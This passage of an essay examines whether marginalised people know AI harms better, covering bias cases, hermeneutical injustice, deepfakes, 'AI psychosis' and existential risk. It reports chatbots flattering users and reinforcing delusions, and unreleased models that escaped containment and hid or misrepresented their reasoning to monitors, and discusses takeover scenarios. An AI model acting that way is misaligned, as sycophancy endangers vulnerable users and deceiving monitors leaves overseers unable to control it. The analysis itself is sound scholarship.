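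Someone still had to think of testing for dialect, and it is unclear from the papers' abstracts who did or why, so this work is hard to count for or against the standpoint argument.

### Journalists got there first

Journalists exposed some harms before academics did. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)* reprints for students a paper that describes the argument that followed. ProPublica called the program discriminatory because it made mistakes at different rates for Black and white defendants who went on to behave the same way. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending whatever a defendant's race.

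Both could be right. Mathematicians soon proved that no score can meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates, except in special cases such as perfect prediction. Journalists had raised the question, and the answer matters for every program of this kind. Courts can also expose harms, since a judge can order a company or government agency to hand over records that researchers would not get by asking.

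Another article in Stoyanovich and Wood's reader cites a CNN report from December 2009 that HP was looking into a claim that its webcams couldn't see Black people. That was more than eight years before *Gender Shades*. Face software developers could have read about the problem in the news during those years, so the delay wasn't only because nobody in the field had experienced it. People had complained, but the field had not yet turned the complaint into a standard test.

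### Question, evidence or motive?

| Case | Where the question came from | Where the evidence came from |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest ads | An ad for Sweeney's name, compared with one for Tanner's | Searches that anyone could have run |
| Gender classification | Buolamwini's experience and earlier studies | Public portraits of politicians |
| Data work | The workers' own jobs | Interviews with co-workers |
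| Health-care scores | Analysis of hospital data | Private records that few researchers could get |
| Toxicity filters | Unclear | Text in different dialects |
| COMPAS | A news investigation | Defendants' scores and later behaviour |

Only the data workers drew much of their evidence from experience of the harm. Sweeney's question came from her experience, as did at least part of Buolamwini's, but both used methods that let people without that experience check the answer. This fits the claim that social position affects which questions occur to people, but it doesn't support the claim that outsiders cannot know about a harm, because anyone with the skills and data could answer the questions once someone had asked them.

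Researchers' motives are harder to establish. When Harvard Kennedy School asked Sweeney how her life had influenced her research, she answered, "It's all been about personal experience." But one of the two turning points she described was an ethicist at MIT telling her that computers were evil, which led her to research privacy. A personal experience can therefore change the course of someone's research without having much to do with their place in society.

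Access to data also mattered at least as much as experience in the health-care case. A Black patient who strongly suspected harm could not have proved it without the data, which a research team could analyze without any prior suspicion. A company trying to find such harms early might do more good by opening its records to outside researchers than by recruiting a more diverse staff, though it could do both.

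### Famous cases are a poor sample

These are the cases people remember, and a discovery that grew out of the researcher's own life makes a better story than one that came from analyzing data. If 20 of 100 discoveries began with personal experience, and half of those 20 but only a tenth of the others became famous, then 10 of the 18 famous discoveries (56 percent) would have begun with personal experience. Someone who knew only the famous ones would think discoveries began that way almost three times as often as they did.

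The bias can also run in the opposite direction. An engineer may get the credit for writing up a fault that a customer reported to a help line months earlier.

No history of AI harms includes the failures, such as a Black engineer who worked on face analysis in 2015 and noticed nothing wrong, or a researcher who saw a suspicious ad, ran a few hundred searches and found no pattern. Without such cases, nobody can say how often being close to a harm leads people to discover it, or how often it misleads them.

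An affected group's share of the people studying such systems also matters. If its members made 20 of 100 discoveries, that would be four times their share at 5 percent of those people, and half their share at 40 percent.

Even the stories that survive aren't always reliable. Sweeney wrote in her 2013 account that Tanner typed her name into Google, but in her interview with Harvard Kennedy School she remembered typing it herself. The difference is small, but emails from the time would be better evidence of who noticed what.

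A fairer study would start from the harms and work back to the people who first reported them. Researchers could draw harms at random from court records, companies' fault logs and collections such as the AI Incident Database. That database would be a skewed source by itself because it depends heavily on the press. They would trace each harm to the earliest complaint they could find, then ask whoever made it how they noticed the harm and how they would describe their own background. Then they could compare how long a harm went unreported when people it affected worked on the system and when they didn't.

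That would still miss every harm that nobody has found. To address this, researchers could add faults that hurt particular groups to a working system and give it to several teams, only some of which include members of those groups. They would then know which faults each team had missed and how many false alarms it had raised. But they could plant only the kinds of harm they had already thought of.

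## Can a harm go unstudied because it has no name?

In 1974 Carmita Wood quit her job as an administrative assistant in a physics laboratory at Cornell University. A distinguished professor there had kept touching her, the stress had given her chronic pain in one arm, and her application for a transfer had failed. According to *Transparency Politics and Its Limits* (Clanchy, 2023), when she applied for unemployment benefits, an official asked why she had resigned, and she could say only that her reasons were "personal". He rejected her claim, and she lost her appeal.

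Wood turned to a former colleague, Lin Farley, who ran a feminist consciousness-raising group. Every woman in the group had experienced something similar. They decided to hold a public meeting about it. To advertise the meeting, they needed a name for what the professor had done, and someone suggested "sexual harassment".

The name came too late to get Wood her benefits. A researcher who went through the Department of Labor's files in 1974 to find out why women left their jobs would not yet have had the name. Wood's file would probably have looked much like those of people who had moved house or wanted a rest.

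### Fricker's conditions

The philosopher Miranda Fricker made Wood's story her main example of *hermeneutical injustice*. People suffer this wrong when they can't make sense of an experience, or can't get others to, because their group had too little say in making the concepts that everyone shares. A case has to meet three conditions:

- The shared concepts have a gap where the person needs one.
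- The person's group had less than a fair chance to contribute to those concepts.
- The gap puts that group at a disadvantage.

Wood had some concepts available, but they fitted badly. To test the fit, Clanchy (2026), in *Against hermeneutical gatekeeping*, follows the philosopher Rachel Fraser in asking what the listener would infer. If Wood had said that the professor flirted too much, the official probably wouldn't have concluded that the professor had seriously wronged her. The official might well have concluded this if she could have said that the professor sexually harassed her, and the official had known the term.

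Fricker blames the gap on women's exclusion from work that produces and spreads concepts, such as journalism, politics, law and academia. (Anna Julia Cooper had already made a similar argument in 1892, when she blamed white men's dominance of the "world of thought" for inaccurate accounts of Black women's lives.) The professor lacked the concept too, but he didn't need it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* compares this to a free health service that leaves out dentistry. Everyone has the same gap in their cover, but it hurts only those who can't afford a dentist.

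Fricker (2016), in *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance*, puts Wood at one end of a scale because she thinks even Wood couldn't fully understand her own experience. Critics doubt this, since Wood would hardly have gone to a feminist group for help if she had no idea what was wrong. At the other end is Joe, an educated white man in Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*. A religious fanatic is stalking him, and he understands what is happening and could explain it to almost anyone except the police, whose form has no box for it.

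### When people refuse a concept

Pohlhaus (2012), in *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice*, argues that Fricker overlooked how often marginalised people have good concepts for their experience that dominant people refuse to use. Pohlhaus calls this refusal *wilful hermeneutical ignorance*. Dotson, in *A Cautionary Tale*, calls the resulting harm to the speaker *contributory injustice*. The speaker understands her own experience but can't add that understanding to what the community knows, because her listeners won't learn her concepts.

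Clanchy illustrates this with Ken Loach's film *I, Daniel Blake*, in which a carpenter recovering from a heart attack applies for a disability benefit. An official asks whether he can raise his arms and dial a telephone. He can, so she concludes that he is fit for work, and she won't listen when he tries to explain. Both know the word "disability", but she applies it only to what she can see.

Fricker replies that her account always had room for groups with concepts of their own. But she thinks much of what people call ignorance of this kind is a lack of knowledge, not of concepts. British films about the Second World War, for example, left out Black soldiers, although everyone in Britain had the concept of a Black soldier. She thinks people are usually to blame for that sort of ignorance, whereas a listener in a case like Wood's may not be.

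How to get a neglected harm studied depends on why it is neglected. A new term can help if researchers have no word for the harm, but it won't do much to persuade researchers who already understand the harm and don't want to hear about it.

### Gaps that are nobody's fault

Suppose engineers reward a cleaning robot for seeing no dirt, and it learns to cover its camera. AI researchers call this *reward hacking*, meaning that a system scores well without doing what its designers intended. Before the term existed, researchers who ran into the problem had no handy way to describe it. But they were the people best placed to invent a word and publish it, so this was an ordinary gap in vocabulary and nobody had shut them out.

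Fricker accepts that some gaps come from social change and don't serve one group's long-term interests. She mentions the teenagers of the early 1960s, who couldn't explain to their parents what was so great about rock'n'roll. She is willing to call this a hermeneutical injustice, since adults created most shared meanings, but not oppression, because people are teenagers for only a few years.

An ordinary gap can still become unfair later. Imagine that a benefits office rewards its automated phone line for keeping calls short, and the system learns to hang up on people with complicated cases. An engineer would recognise this as reward hacking, but a claimant knows only that the line keeps going dead, and the office logs her complaint as a network fault. Clanchy counts a concept as available between two people only if both know it, so the engineers' term doesn't help the claimant when she rings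 the office. Not knowing engineers' jargon isn't an injustice by itself, but it begins to look like one if claimants never have any say in how the office describes its faults.

### Sexual deepfakes

In late 2017 a Reddit user calling himself "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos in which he had put famous actresses' faces on other women's bodies. His username became the word for the technique, so the name came from a man who made the videos, and it describes his method rather than the harm. Earlier that year, the legal scholars Clare McGlynn and Erika Rackley had proposed a better concept, "image-based sexual abuse", which covers altered images as well as real ones shared without consent.

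Whether the victims suffered a hermeneutical injustice depends on whom they were talking to. A police officer who hears that a video is fake may infer that it hasn't really harmed anyone. The woman is then in much the same position as Joe, and her group has also had less than its share of influence over the law. Another officer may understand exactly what is wrong but find no law against it, in which case he has the concepts he needs and only a legislature can help.

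The dates suggest that the missing law was the bigger problem. Scholars had a usable concept at about the time the videos appeared, but many "revenge porn" laws covered only real images. Virginia extended its law to fakes in 2019, and the United States made publishing them a federal crime in 2025. Some of that delay may have come from the refusal Pohlhaus describes, and some probably came from the usual slowness of legislatures and disagreement about free speech. Telling these causes apart would require evidence of what legislators had heard and understood.

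Research followed quickly, but much of the early technical work was on telling fakes from real footage. Detection helps a voter who sees a video of a politician apparently confessing to a crime, but it does little for a woman whose colleagues know that a video of her is fake and watch it anyway. The word "deepfake" may have encouraged this focus by suggesting that the main problem is deception, though researchers may also have chosen detection because it is easy to measure.

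### People wrongly suspected of using AI

In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) coined the term *perceptual harms* for the harms that occur when suspicion that someone used AI, whether or not they did, leads people to treat social groups differently. Earlier studies had found that people trust a writer less if they suspect AI was involved, but hadn't examined whether some groups suffer more from this than others.

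The researchers ran three online experiments, on gender, race and nationality. Participants read press releases attributed to freelance writers with invented names and photographs. In the nationality experiment, some writers were called Jun Liu or Fai Zhang and others Brett Larsen or Graham Meyer. Participants said whether they thought each writer had used AI, rated the writing and said how likely they would be to hire the person.

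Kadoma and colleagues found some evidence that participants suspected men more than women of using AI, and writers with East Asian names more than those with names like Larsen. Suspected writers got lower ratings and worse hiring prospects, but there was no evidence that suspicion hurt one group's ratings or prospects more than another's.

This fits Fricker's conditions poorly. If a client wrongly accuses a freelancer of using a chatbot, she can say "I wrote it myself", and the client will understand her. Her problem is getting him to believe her. Fricker calls disbelief caused by prejudice *testimonial injustice*, which is a different wrong. And men, the group that participants in the gender experiment seem to have suspected more, have had plenty of influence over shared concepts.

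The term may still be useful. Individual freelancers could already describe what had happened to them, but researchers needed a category before they could compare groups. In this case, the people who supplied the concept also did the first study of it.

### Chatbots and delusions

In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail tried to kill Queen Elizabeth II with a crossbow after his chatbot "girlfriend" told him his plan was very wise. This is the earliest of the well-known cases listed in *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (Nielsen and Osler, 2026). Two years later the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in an editorial that chatbots might lead vulnerable people into delusions. The idea became widely known only in 2025, when newspapers began writing about "AI psychosis". That August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. The same month, a former technology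 executive killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT repeatedly agreed that she was poisoning him.

It is hard to say who needed the concept. Wood knew that something was wrong and couldn't explain it. But someone who believes that a chatbot has revealed the hidden nature of reality usually thinks the discovery is wonderful, and a new word won't change his mind. His family may need the concept more, because if his sister tells a doctor that he talks to his computer all night, the doctor may conclude only that he is lonely and sleeping badly.

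The evidence of exclusion is also mixed. People with mental illnesses often struggle to have their accounts taken seriously, and several philosophers have argued that they suffer hermeneutical injustices. But chatbots this fluent were new to everybody, and a psychiatrist raised the danger within a year of ChatGPT's release. This looks mostly like an ordinary gap in knowledge rather than a result of exclusion, though mentally ill people's low standing may have made doctors and companies slower to listen.

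AI researchers already had part of the concept. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic documented *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The term describes what the system does, and many of the tests that followed measured how far models would abandon the truth to please someone. In one test, which used questions on mathematics and medicine, models gave up a correct answer to agree with a mistaken user about 15 percent of the time. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test, Psychosis-bench, of what the same habit might do to someone losing touch with reality. Every model reinforced simulated users' delusions to some degree. On average, models offered a safety intervention in only about 40 percent of the turns that called for one, and larger models did no better.

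This gives the standpoint argument some support. Researchers noticed the fault that showed up in their own tests, and a psychiatrist thought of what it might do to his patients. But his profession may explain his insight better than his social position does, since he is a full professor. His suggestion also didn't prompt much research by itself. Most of the work seems to have followed the press reports and lawsuits of 2025, which made the harm hard to ignore. In May 2026 Nielsen and Osler still found no systematic empirical research, only anecdotes, case reports and commentaries.

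### Is "AI psychosis" a good name?

Having a medical name for a condition can be a relief. Before doctors recognised postnatal depression, husbands, friends and doctors often treated mothers who had it with suspicion, and the mothers couldn't make sense of it themselves. Au Yeung and colleagues think that recognising AI-associated psychosis could bring similar benefits. Doctors might ask new patients about chatbots, researchers could agree on what counts as a case, and regulators could log harms as they log the side effects of medicines. They also credit public discussion of the subject with pushing companies to add safeguards.

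But they give several reasons for caution. Existing diagnoses may already cover these patients, with chatbot use as one factor that triggers or prolongs an illness. The popular label also implies that AI causes psychosis, which nobody has established. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07 percent of its 800 million weekly users, or roughly 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That estimate doesn't distinguish people whom a chatbot made ill from people who were already ill and happened to use one.

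Nielsen and Osler object that the name lumps together conditions that doctors have good reason to keep apart. An early definition covered any psychiatric symptom that began or got worse after heavy chatbot use, so it would have included an anxious person who worried more and slept less. Grouping patients by what their delusions are about has the same problem. A patient who is sure that his neighbours are spying on him may have schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease, and each needs different treatment. The same could be true of patients who are sure that their chatbot is a god. Even the famous cases don't obviously belong together, since the Raines allege in their lawsuit that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach", which doesn't require a delusion.

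They also worry that the name will lead people to treat fairly ordinary beliefs as symptoms. A common theme in reported cases is the belief that an AI is conscious. But Au Yeung and colleagues cite a 2026 YouGov poll in which roughly 10 to 20 percent of American adults said that some AI systems already are. Those people may be wrong, but a label that made tens of millions of them look ill would not help anyone find the few who are ill.

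The commentary *AI psychosis is not a new threat* points out that people with psychosis have long worked the technology of their day into their delusions. It also notes that books and films, unlike chatbots, don't answer back. Nielsen and Osler agree that this relationship is new, and they propose a different concept for it, "existential drift". A person may gradually settle into a private world while still feeling in touch with a shared one, because the chatbot keeps replying. On their account this need not involve psychosis or even a delusion, so a researcher who recruited only psychotic patients would miss it.

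The sceptics of a new diagnosis have the stronger argument, but their objections aren't reasons against studying the harm. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists take a "technological history", asking patients which systems they use and how much. Doctors can do this without deciding what to call the condition or whether chatbots cause it, and their notes would help settle both questions. A loose name was probably good enough to start the research, but it shouldn't stop researchers from looking for harms that don't fit it.

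### No box on the form

Researchers tend to turn a set of names for harms into a taxonomy, and people who report harms then have to choose from it. Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026) warn in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* that classification schemes can keep gaps in place.

Suppose a database of AI incidents receives 1,000 reports, 40 of them from people wrongly suspected of using AI. The form offers "discrimination", "privacy", "misinformation" and "other". Staff file 25 of the 40 under discrimination, 5 under misinformation and 10 under other. A researcher who checks the totals will see no sign of the problem, a funder may conclude that it is rare, and nobody will have a reason to add a category. Reading the "other" reports once a year would help, but would turn up only a quarter of the cases. It would be better to keep people's own descriptions and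 search all of them again whenever someone proposes a new kind of harm.

Kadoma and colleagues note that much of the existing work on AI harms concerns what models produce or how well they work for their users. That focus can miss perceptual harms, such as those from being wrongly suspected of using AI, because the person harmed may never have used it. The researchers could still place these harms under "societal harm" in an existing taxonomy, but a category that broad wouldn't have led anyone to look for them.

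Measurements can also miss harms that have no name. Quaresmini and colleagues propose measuring hermeneutical injustice as the difference between the concepts available in principle and those a person can actually use. That would work for a claimant who doesn't know a term that engineers use every day. But if "available" means already in the shared stock, Wood's score in 1974 would have been zero, because that stock didn't yet include "sexual harassment". The measure would then miss the case that Fricker built her theory on. Quaresmini and colleagues say they aim to capture only some aspects of these injustices, and this seems to be one their measure can't capture.

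Clanchy suggests a way to help people before anyone has named the harm. Wood had to make the official understand her only because the state refused benefits to people who resigned entirely by choice. With a generous universal basic income, she wouldn't have needed to explain herself to him. Similarly, a website could remove any sexual image of a person at her request, without requiring her to say which rule it breaks. Some people would abuse this, and the site would collect less information about why people want images removed, so researchers might learn about new harms more slowly. The site could ask for an optional reason afterwards.

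Some writers also claim that generative AI itself causes hermeneutical injustice. Lockwood (2026) argues in *Equity Bias* that chatbots learn mostly from dominant groups' ways of describing the world and then pass these on to people who use them like search engines. For example, a chatbot trained only on text published by 1974 would probably have told Carmita Wood that the professor was flirting. This claim is about what AI does to its users, and it could be true even if AI safety researchers had overlooked nothing.

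## Can anyone know better about a risk that threatens everyone?

A fraud-detection program never freezes its designers' payments, but if an advanced AI system escaped human control and killed everyone, its designers would die too.

A critic can make a good case that no group knows better than others about the risk of human extinction. Standpoint theorists trace a group's advantage to social relations its members have lived through, and nobody has lived through extinction. No group would escape it, so every group has a reason to find out whether it is coming. Its likelihood also depends largely on technical questions, such as whether an AI system with almost any goal would gather resources and resist shutdown because both would help it reach that goal. A person's social position, whether as an AI company's cleaner or its owner, doesn't help them answer that question.

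Astronomers work out an asteroid's path from measurements, and their class or nationality makes no difference to where it will land. If the risk of an AI catastrophe were entirely like the risk from an asteroid, researchers who study it could ignore the standpoint argument, whatever they had overlooked about hiring software.

Contrary to the objection, some people can know more than others about a danger that everyone faces. All the passengers on a plane will die if a wing comes off, but the mechanic who inspected the wing knows more about the danger than they do. When a risk threatens everyone, no group can have an advantage from being the only people at risk, though it could have one for another reason. The difficulty for standpoint theorists is to find an advantage that belongs to marginalised people.

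### "Once we're all extinct"

Democracy Now!'s *Artificial Intelligence “Godfathers” Call for Regulation* is the transcript of a June 2023 discussion that included the physicist Max Tegmark and Tawana Petty of the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. Petty described false arrests in Detroit and police using face recognition on protesters, and complained that the mostly white men now warning about the future had ignored the women who warned about existing harms years earlier. Tegmark replied that humanity might lose control of AI within a few years, and that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter".

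Silva and Oduro quote this line to show how AI safety puts other harms aside, but it is less dismissive in context. Tegmark had just said he strongly supported everything Petty had said, and had compared choosing between the two kinds of risk to giving up cancer prevention because it distracts from stroke prevention.

Tegmark's remark is true, but it concerns only how bad extinction would be. It would also be true of an asteroid with a one-in-a-trillion chance of hitting the Earth, and nobody would set aside all other work for that. To show that the risk should take priority, he also needs a probability and some reason to think that research can lower it. His comparison with cancer and strokes is limited too, because a whole society can work on both, but a safety group with ten researchers has to choose.

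Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in the same discussion, gave a better reason for not treating the two kinds of risk as rivals. He said that AI destabilising democracy would be bad in itself and would also make the risk of extinction harder to deal with. On this view, some present harms help cause later ones, and people who suffer the present harms may know something about how the later ones begin.

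### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the *decisive* hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The usual example is a superintelligent system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes over computers, which make it better at taking over factories and power stations, and it kills people because they might switch it off. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

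Her example of the gradual route, set in 2040, is a collapse that no AI system could have caused alone. Fakes are so common that people can't trust the news or even a message from a friend. Criminals have linked hacked household devices into networks that can attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens, who have learned to keep quiet, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs. Then a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, distrust hinders recovery, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

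Kasirzadeh doesn't appeal to standpoint theory, but it applies more readily to the gradual route, because the early stages are ordinary harms that reach some people before others. Suppose claimants whose payments were frozen stop opening letters from the city. They know they no longer trust it, while officials may see only a drop in appeals and think things are going well. If the city later tells them to evacuate or boil their water, many won't believe it. A researcher studying how AI could weaken a city's response to an emergency would benefit from asking the claimants.

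But the claimants can't tell from their own lives whether lost trust in one city will combine with hacked refrigerators and automated trading to bring down civilisation, and nobody else can tell yet either. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that her model is too complex to predict anything by arguing that its complexity is a reason to monitor how disruptions interact and to look for early warnings. She suggests a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as regulators do to spot risks to the whole financial system. People whom AI has harmed would be useful informants for those bodies, though somebody else would have to combine their reports.

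She also has to show that a collapse would be permanent, since past civilisations have fallen without ruining humanity's long-term prospects. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread fast, but since the world mostly recovered, it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

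Even a sudden takeover would have a social history, because somebody has to build the system and perhaps overrule a colleague who advises against it. An asteroid has no such history, so the comparison fails on this point whichever of Kasirzadeh's hypotheses is right.

### Who suffers in a disaster that people survive?

Most of the catastrophes that AI might cause would leave many people alive, and would harm some people more than others. In a month-long blackout, a family with a generator and savings will be uncomfortable. A man on a home ventilator may die on the first day, and a woman who lives on daily wages may run out of food in the first week. Planners who have never lived without savings could easily underestimate how soon people get desperate. The case for an advantage and its limits are much the same here as with welfare fraud software, since the woman on daily wages has no special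 knowledge of how long engineers would take to repair the grid.

Some critics say that the word "existential" already favours one group's fears. At Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, according to Tech Policy Press, Kamala Harris asked whether it isn't existential for a woman when an abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes. Victor Zhenyi Wang reads this as asking "safety for whom?" When philosophers write that a subject S knows some proposition p, feminist critics ask who S is, and Wang connects the two questions. But Harris used "existential" differently from the researchers at the summit, who meant the survival of humanity. The woman is an authority on how badly the threat affects her, and a researcher should take her word for it, but her experience has no bearing on how likely AI is to kill everyone.

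Silva and Oduro deepen this criticism with Sylvia Wynter's account of how the West came to define the human. As they explain it, Christian societies defined being human through contrasts such as mortal and immortal. Modern secular thought replaced these with a contrast between rational humans and a "subhuman other", which served to justify slavery and colonialism. Wynter calls such an account a *descriptive statement* of the human. Silva and Oduro argue that the scope of AI safety works the same way, and that it separates catastrophe from bias by who is harmed, not by how severe the harm is.

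How people define humanity would make no difference in a literal extinction, which would kill Black people along with everyone else. The definition more plausibly matters for disasters that people survive, and for what would count as a good outcome. Someone who pictures "humanity" as people much like himself might call the future a success if those people flourished while others had no say in it.

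The claim about where the line falls is also untested, because Silva and Oduro's counts didn't measure severity. A fair test would compare harms of about the same size that fall on different groups. Suppose a company's safety framework had a threshold for a cyberattack that cut 100,000 people off from hospital care, but none for biased software that did the same to 100,000 Black patients. That difference would be hard to explain by severity. The company might still say the cyberattack could grow much larger, so the test would also have to compare how far each harm might spread.

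### Peoples who have already lost a world

The objection assumes that nobody has experienced a catastrophe of this kind. That is true of extinction, but some societies have lived through the destruction of nearly everything they depended on. Whyte, a Potawatomi scholar writing about climate change rather than AI, objects in *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* to stories in which a stable present gives way to a terrible future. He argues that many Indigenous people have already endured what others dread, including ecosystem collapse, economic ruin and forced relocation. In the nineteenth century the United States forced some Potawatomi to move from the Great Lakes to the Great Plains. Whyte (2019) writes in *climate change an unprecedentedly old catastrophe* that they moved about 1,000 miles and had to adjust rapidly to a different climate and ecosystem.

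Whyte thinks his ancestors would see the present as a dystopia, partly because their descendants have lost so much collective power to run their own affairs. This comes close to one meaning of "loss of control" in AI safety, a future in which people survive but no longer decide much. Whyte also suggests that the settlers' behavior probably surprised his ancestors. Leaders in the region were used to making strangers into kin and to hearing from women with authority. The settlers assumed they already owned the land and saw no need to do either. Someone who writes scenarios about a powerful newcomer could learn from this that the newcomer may not accept the rules everyone else bargains by.

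So Indigenous people may have an advantage in judging how severe a collapse would be and what helps a society survive one. They still live with the effects of removal, and Whyte describes how they preserve knowledge of it in memories, stories and ways of thinking about ancestors and descendants. Other people can learn much of this by reading him or, better, by working with the communities he describes, as Dror and Tilton would expect.

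The parallel with colonisation can't be used to estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is. Colonisation is evidence that a stronger party may destroy a weaker one's way of life, but not of how likely a machine is to become the stronger party. Settlers were also human, with motives that other people could learn to predict. And anyone who can describe a catastrophe survived it, so their experience may be a poor guide to one that nobody would survive.

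### Imagination and theory

No one can learn about extinction from experience, so it is a hard case for any theory that relies on experience. Hester (2024), in *Sight Beyond Site*, argues from within feminism that lived experience "can only take us so far". She quotes the cultural theorist Mark Fisher's remark that the "totality is not given to you in experience". Workers feel the effects of an economic system every day but can't observe the whole system. Understanding it takes abstract reasoning and imagination, which let people think about things they have never encountered. Hester doesn't discuss AI, but her point applies easily to machines that don't exist yet.

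Hester thinks some people are better than others at imagining other points of view. The writer Frankie Huang observes that people of colour grow up with films and books full of characters unlike themselves, so they get a lot of practice at finding common ground. White critics get less, and often treat work by people of colour as not meant for them. Hester concludes that people on the margins may be better at this kind of imagining, though the skill comes from practice and others can develop it.

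That might help a researcher foresee how people in another country would react to an AI system, but it is much less clear that it would help anyone foresee what the system itself would do. Hester cites Toole's point that imagining another person's perspective gets harder as the social distance grows. A superintelligence, if anyone builds one, would be more distant from us than a person from an unfamiliar culture.

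Hester also warns that people who meet a strange idea can either change how they think to accommodate it or distort it to fit what they already know. A historian of empire may picture a dangerous AI as a colonial army, a programmer may picture it as a very good chess engine, and both may be wrong while believing they have had an insight. This is a reason to include people with different backgrounds on a team that writes scenarios, but not to expect marginalised people's scenarios to be more accurate than the rest.

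### The values in the definition

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that a small group has built its own values into the main definitions used in existential-risk studies. They call these values the "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism (the hope that technology will let people become something better than human), total utilitarianism (the view that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall) and a strong form of longtermism.

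The philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential definition of existential risk covers extinction, but also the permanent loss of humanity's potential for "desirable future development". He counts never reaching technological maturity as one way to lose that potential. Cremer and Kemp point out that a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology would therefore count as an existential catastrophe, as would a nuclear war that killed everyone next year. They doubt many people would agree. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90 percent of the 760 respondents were men.

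Values like these can change what a field studies even when everyone agrees on the facts. Researchers might agree that one project would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million and that another would certainly save a million lives this decade, but disagree about which to pursue.

- Someone who counts only the 8 billion people alive now will value the first project at 8,000 lives, so the second is far better.
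- One estimate that Cremer and Kemp cite puts the number of people who could live in the future at 10¹⁶, even if humanity never leaves the Earth. Someone who counts all of them equally will value the first project at 10 billion lives, which makes it 10,000 times better than the second.

Critics of the field's priorities will find its values a better target than its forecasts. But Cremer and Kemp concede that being unrepresentative "says nothing" about whether the values are right, and it would be odd to claim that poverty or racism gives people special knowledge of how much future lives are worth. Their stronger argument is that philosophers disagree about these questions, so it is risky to let a small group settle them for everyone. They want researchers to study how likely extinction is separately from how bad it would be.

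Defenders can reply that people with unusual values often specialise. If longtermists are overrepresented in one small field and nearly absent from most others, society may still get a reasonable mix of research. This reply is fair as long as the field's members don't tell governments that everyone shares their priorities. Defenders can also say that people don't have to be longtermists to worry about AI. A one-in-a-hundred chance of killing everyone alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths, even without counting future people.

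### Staff who can see the unreleased models

Well-paid specialists have the clearest advantage on some of these questions. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, the journalist Madison Mills (2026), not to be confused with the philosopher Charles Mills, reported for Axios on what more than two dozen sources said about debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be safely released. The models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Nobody outside the companies could have learned this by using the public models.

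Outside evaluators can share this advantage if a company gives them access. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI gave investigators transcripts of its agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what the transcripts revealed about how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together.

Access to AI models matters more than it did when everyone had to rely on thought experiments. Kasirzadeh retells one from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, in which an AI that has to prove the Riemann hypothesis takes over the Earth's resources to build computers. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician has now used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the hypothesis. One proof without a takeover doesn't refute Minsky's worry about more powerful systems, but researchers inside the labs that build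 capable models can now check some claims about how those models pursue a goal by watching them.

This fits part of standpoint theory surprisingly well, since these employees, like Marx's factory workers, do the work. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profits first. Employees may also have to work out together what is going on, since an engineer who sees one odd transcript could blame a bug until colleagues on other teams describe the same thing.

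But AI researchers aren't marginalised in society at large, so their advantage doesn't support the claim that marginalised people know better. It is closer to the advantage Wu described for industry scientists who keep their findings private.

Access has limits as well. People who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues, and staff may have money or friendships at stake. Some of Mills's sources thought the problem was fixable, while others thought companies should stop training new models entirely. They could probably agree on much of what the current models had done, but they disagreed about the future, which none of them had seen. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, so deciding whether to release a model addresses only part of the danger.

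### Five questions in one

The question "Who knows best about AI catastrophe?" has no single answer because it combines several questions, and an advantage in answering one may not help with another.

| Part of the question | Example | Who might know better |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Would an advanced system resist human control? | People with technical skill and access to the strongest models |
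| Pathways | How could smaller failures add up to a collapse? | People who meet the early failures, but only for the stages they see |
| Severity | What would a month without power do? | For disasters short of extinction, people with the least to fall back on and people whose societies have been through a collapse |
| Acceptable risk | Would the benefits justify a 1 percent chance of disaster? | Nobody on everyone's behalf, though people usually know best what they themselves would lose |
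| Priority | What should a safety group study next? | Nobody overall, since it depends on all the other answers and on what research can achieve |

Knowledge of society has some bearing on probability too. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a company builds a system powerful enough to be dangerous, a 20 percent chance that such a system would try to escape control, and a 50 percent chance that safeguards and institutions would then fail. The overall risk is 5 percent. If people who deal with those institutions every day persuade her that the chance of failure is really 80 percent, the risk rises significantly, to 8 percent. But experts might put the chance that the system would try to escape anywhere from 1 to 90 percent, which would move the total from 0.25 to 22.5 percent. With these numbers, most of the uncertainty is about that technical question, where social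 position helps least.

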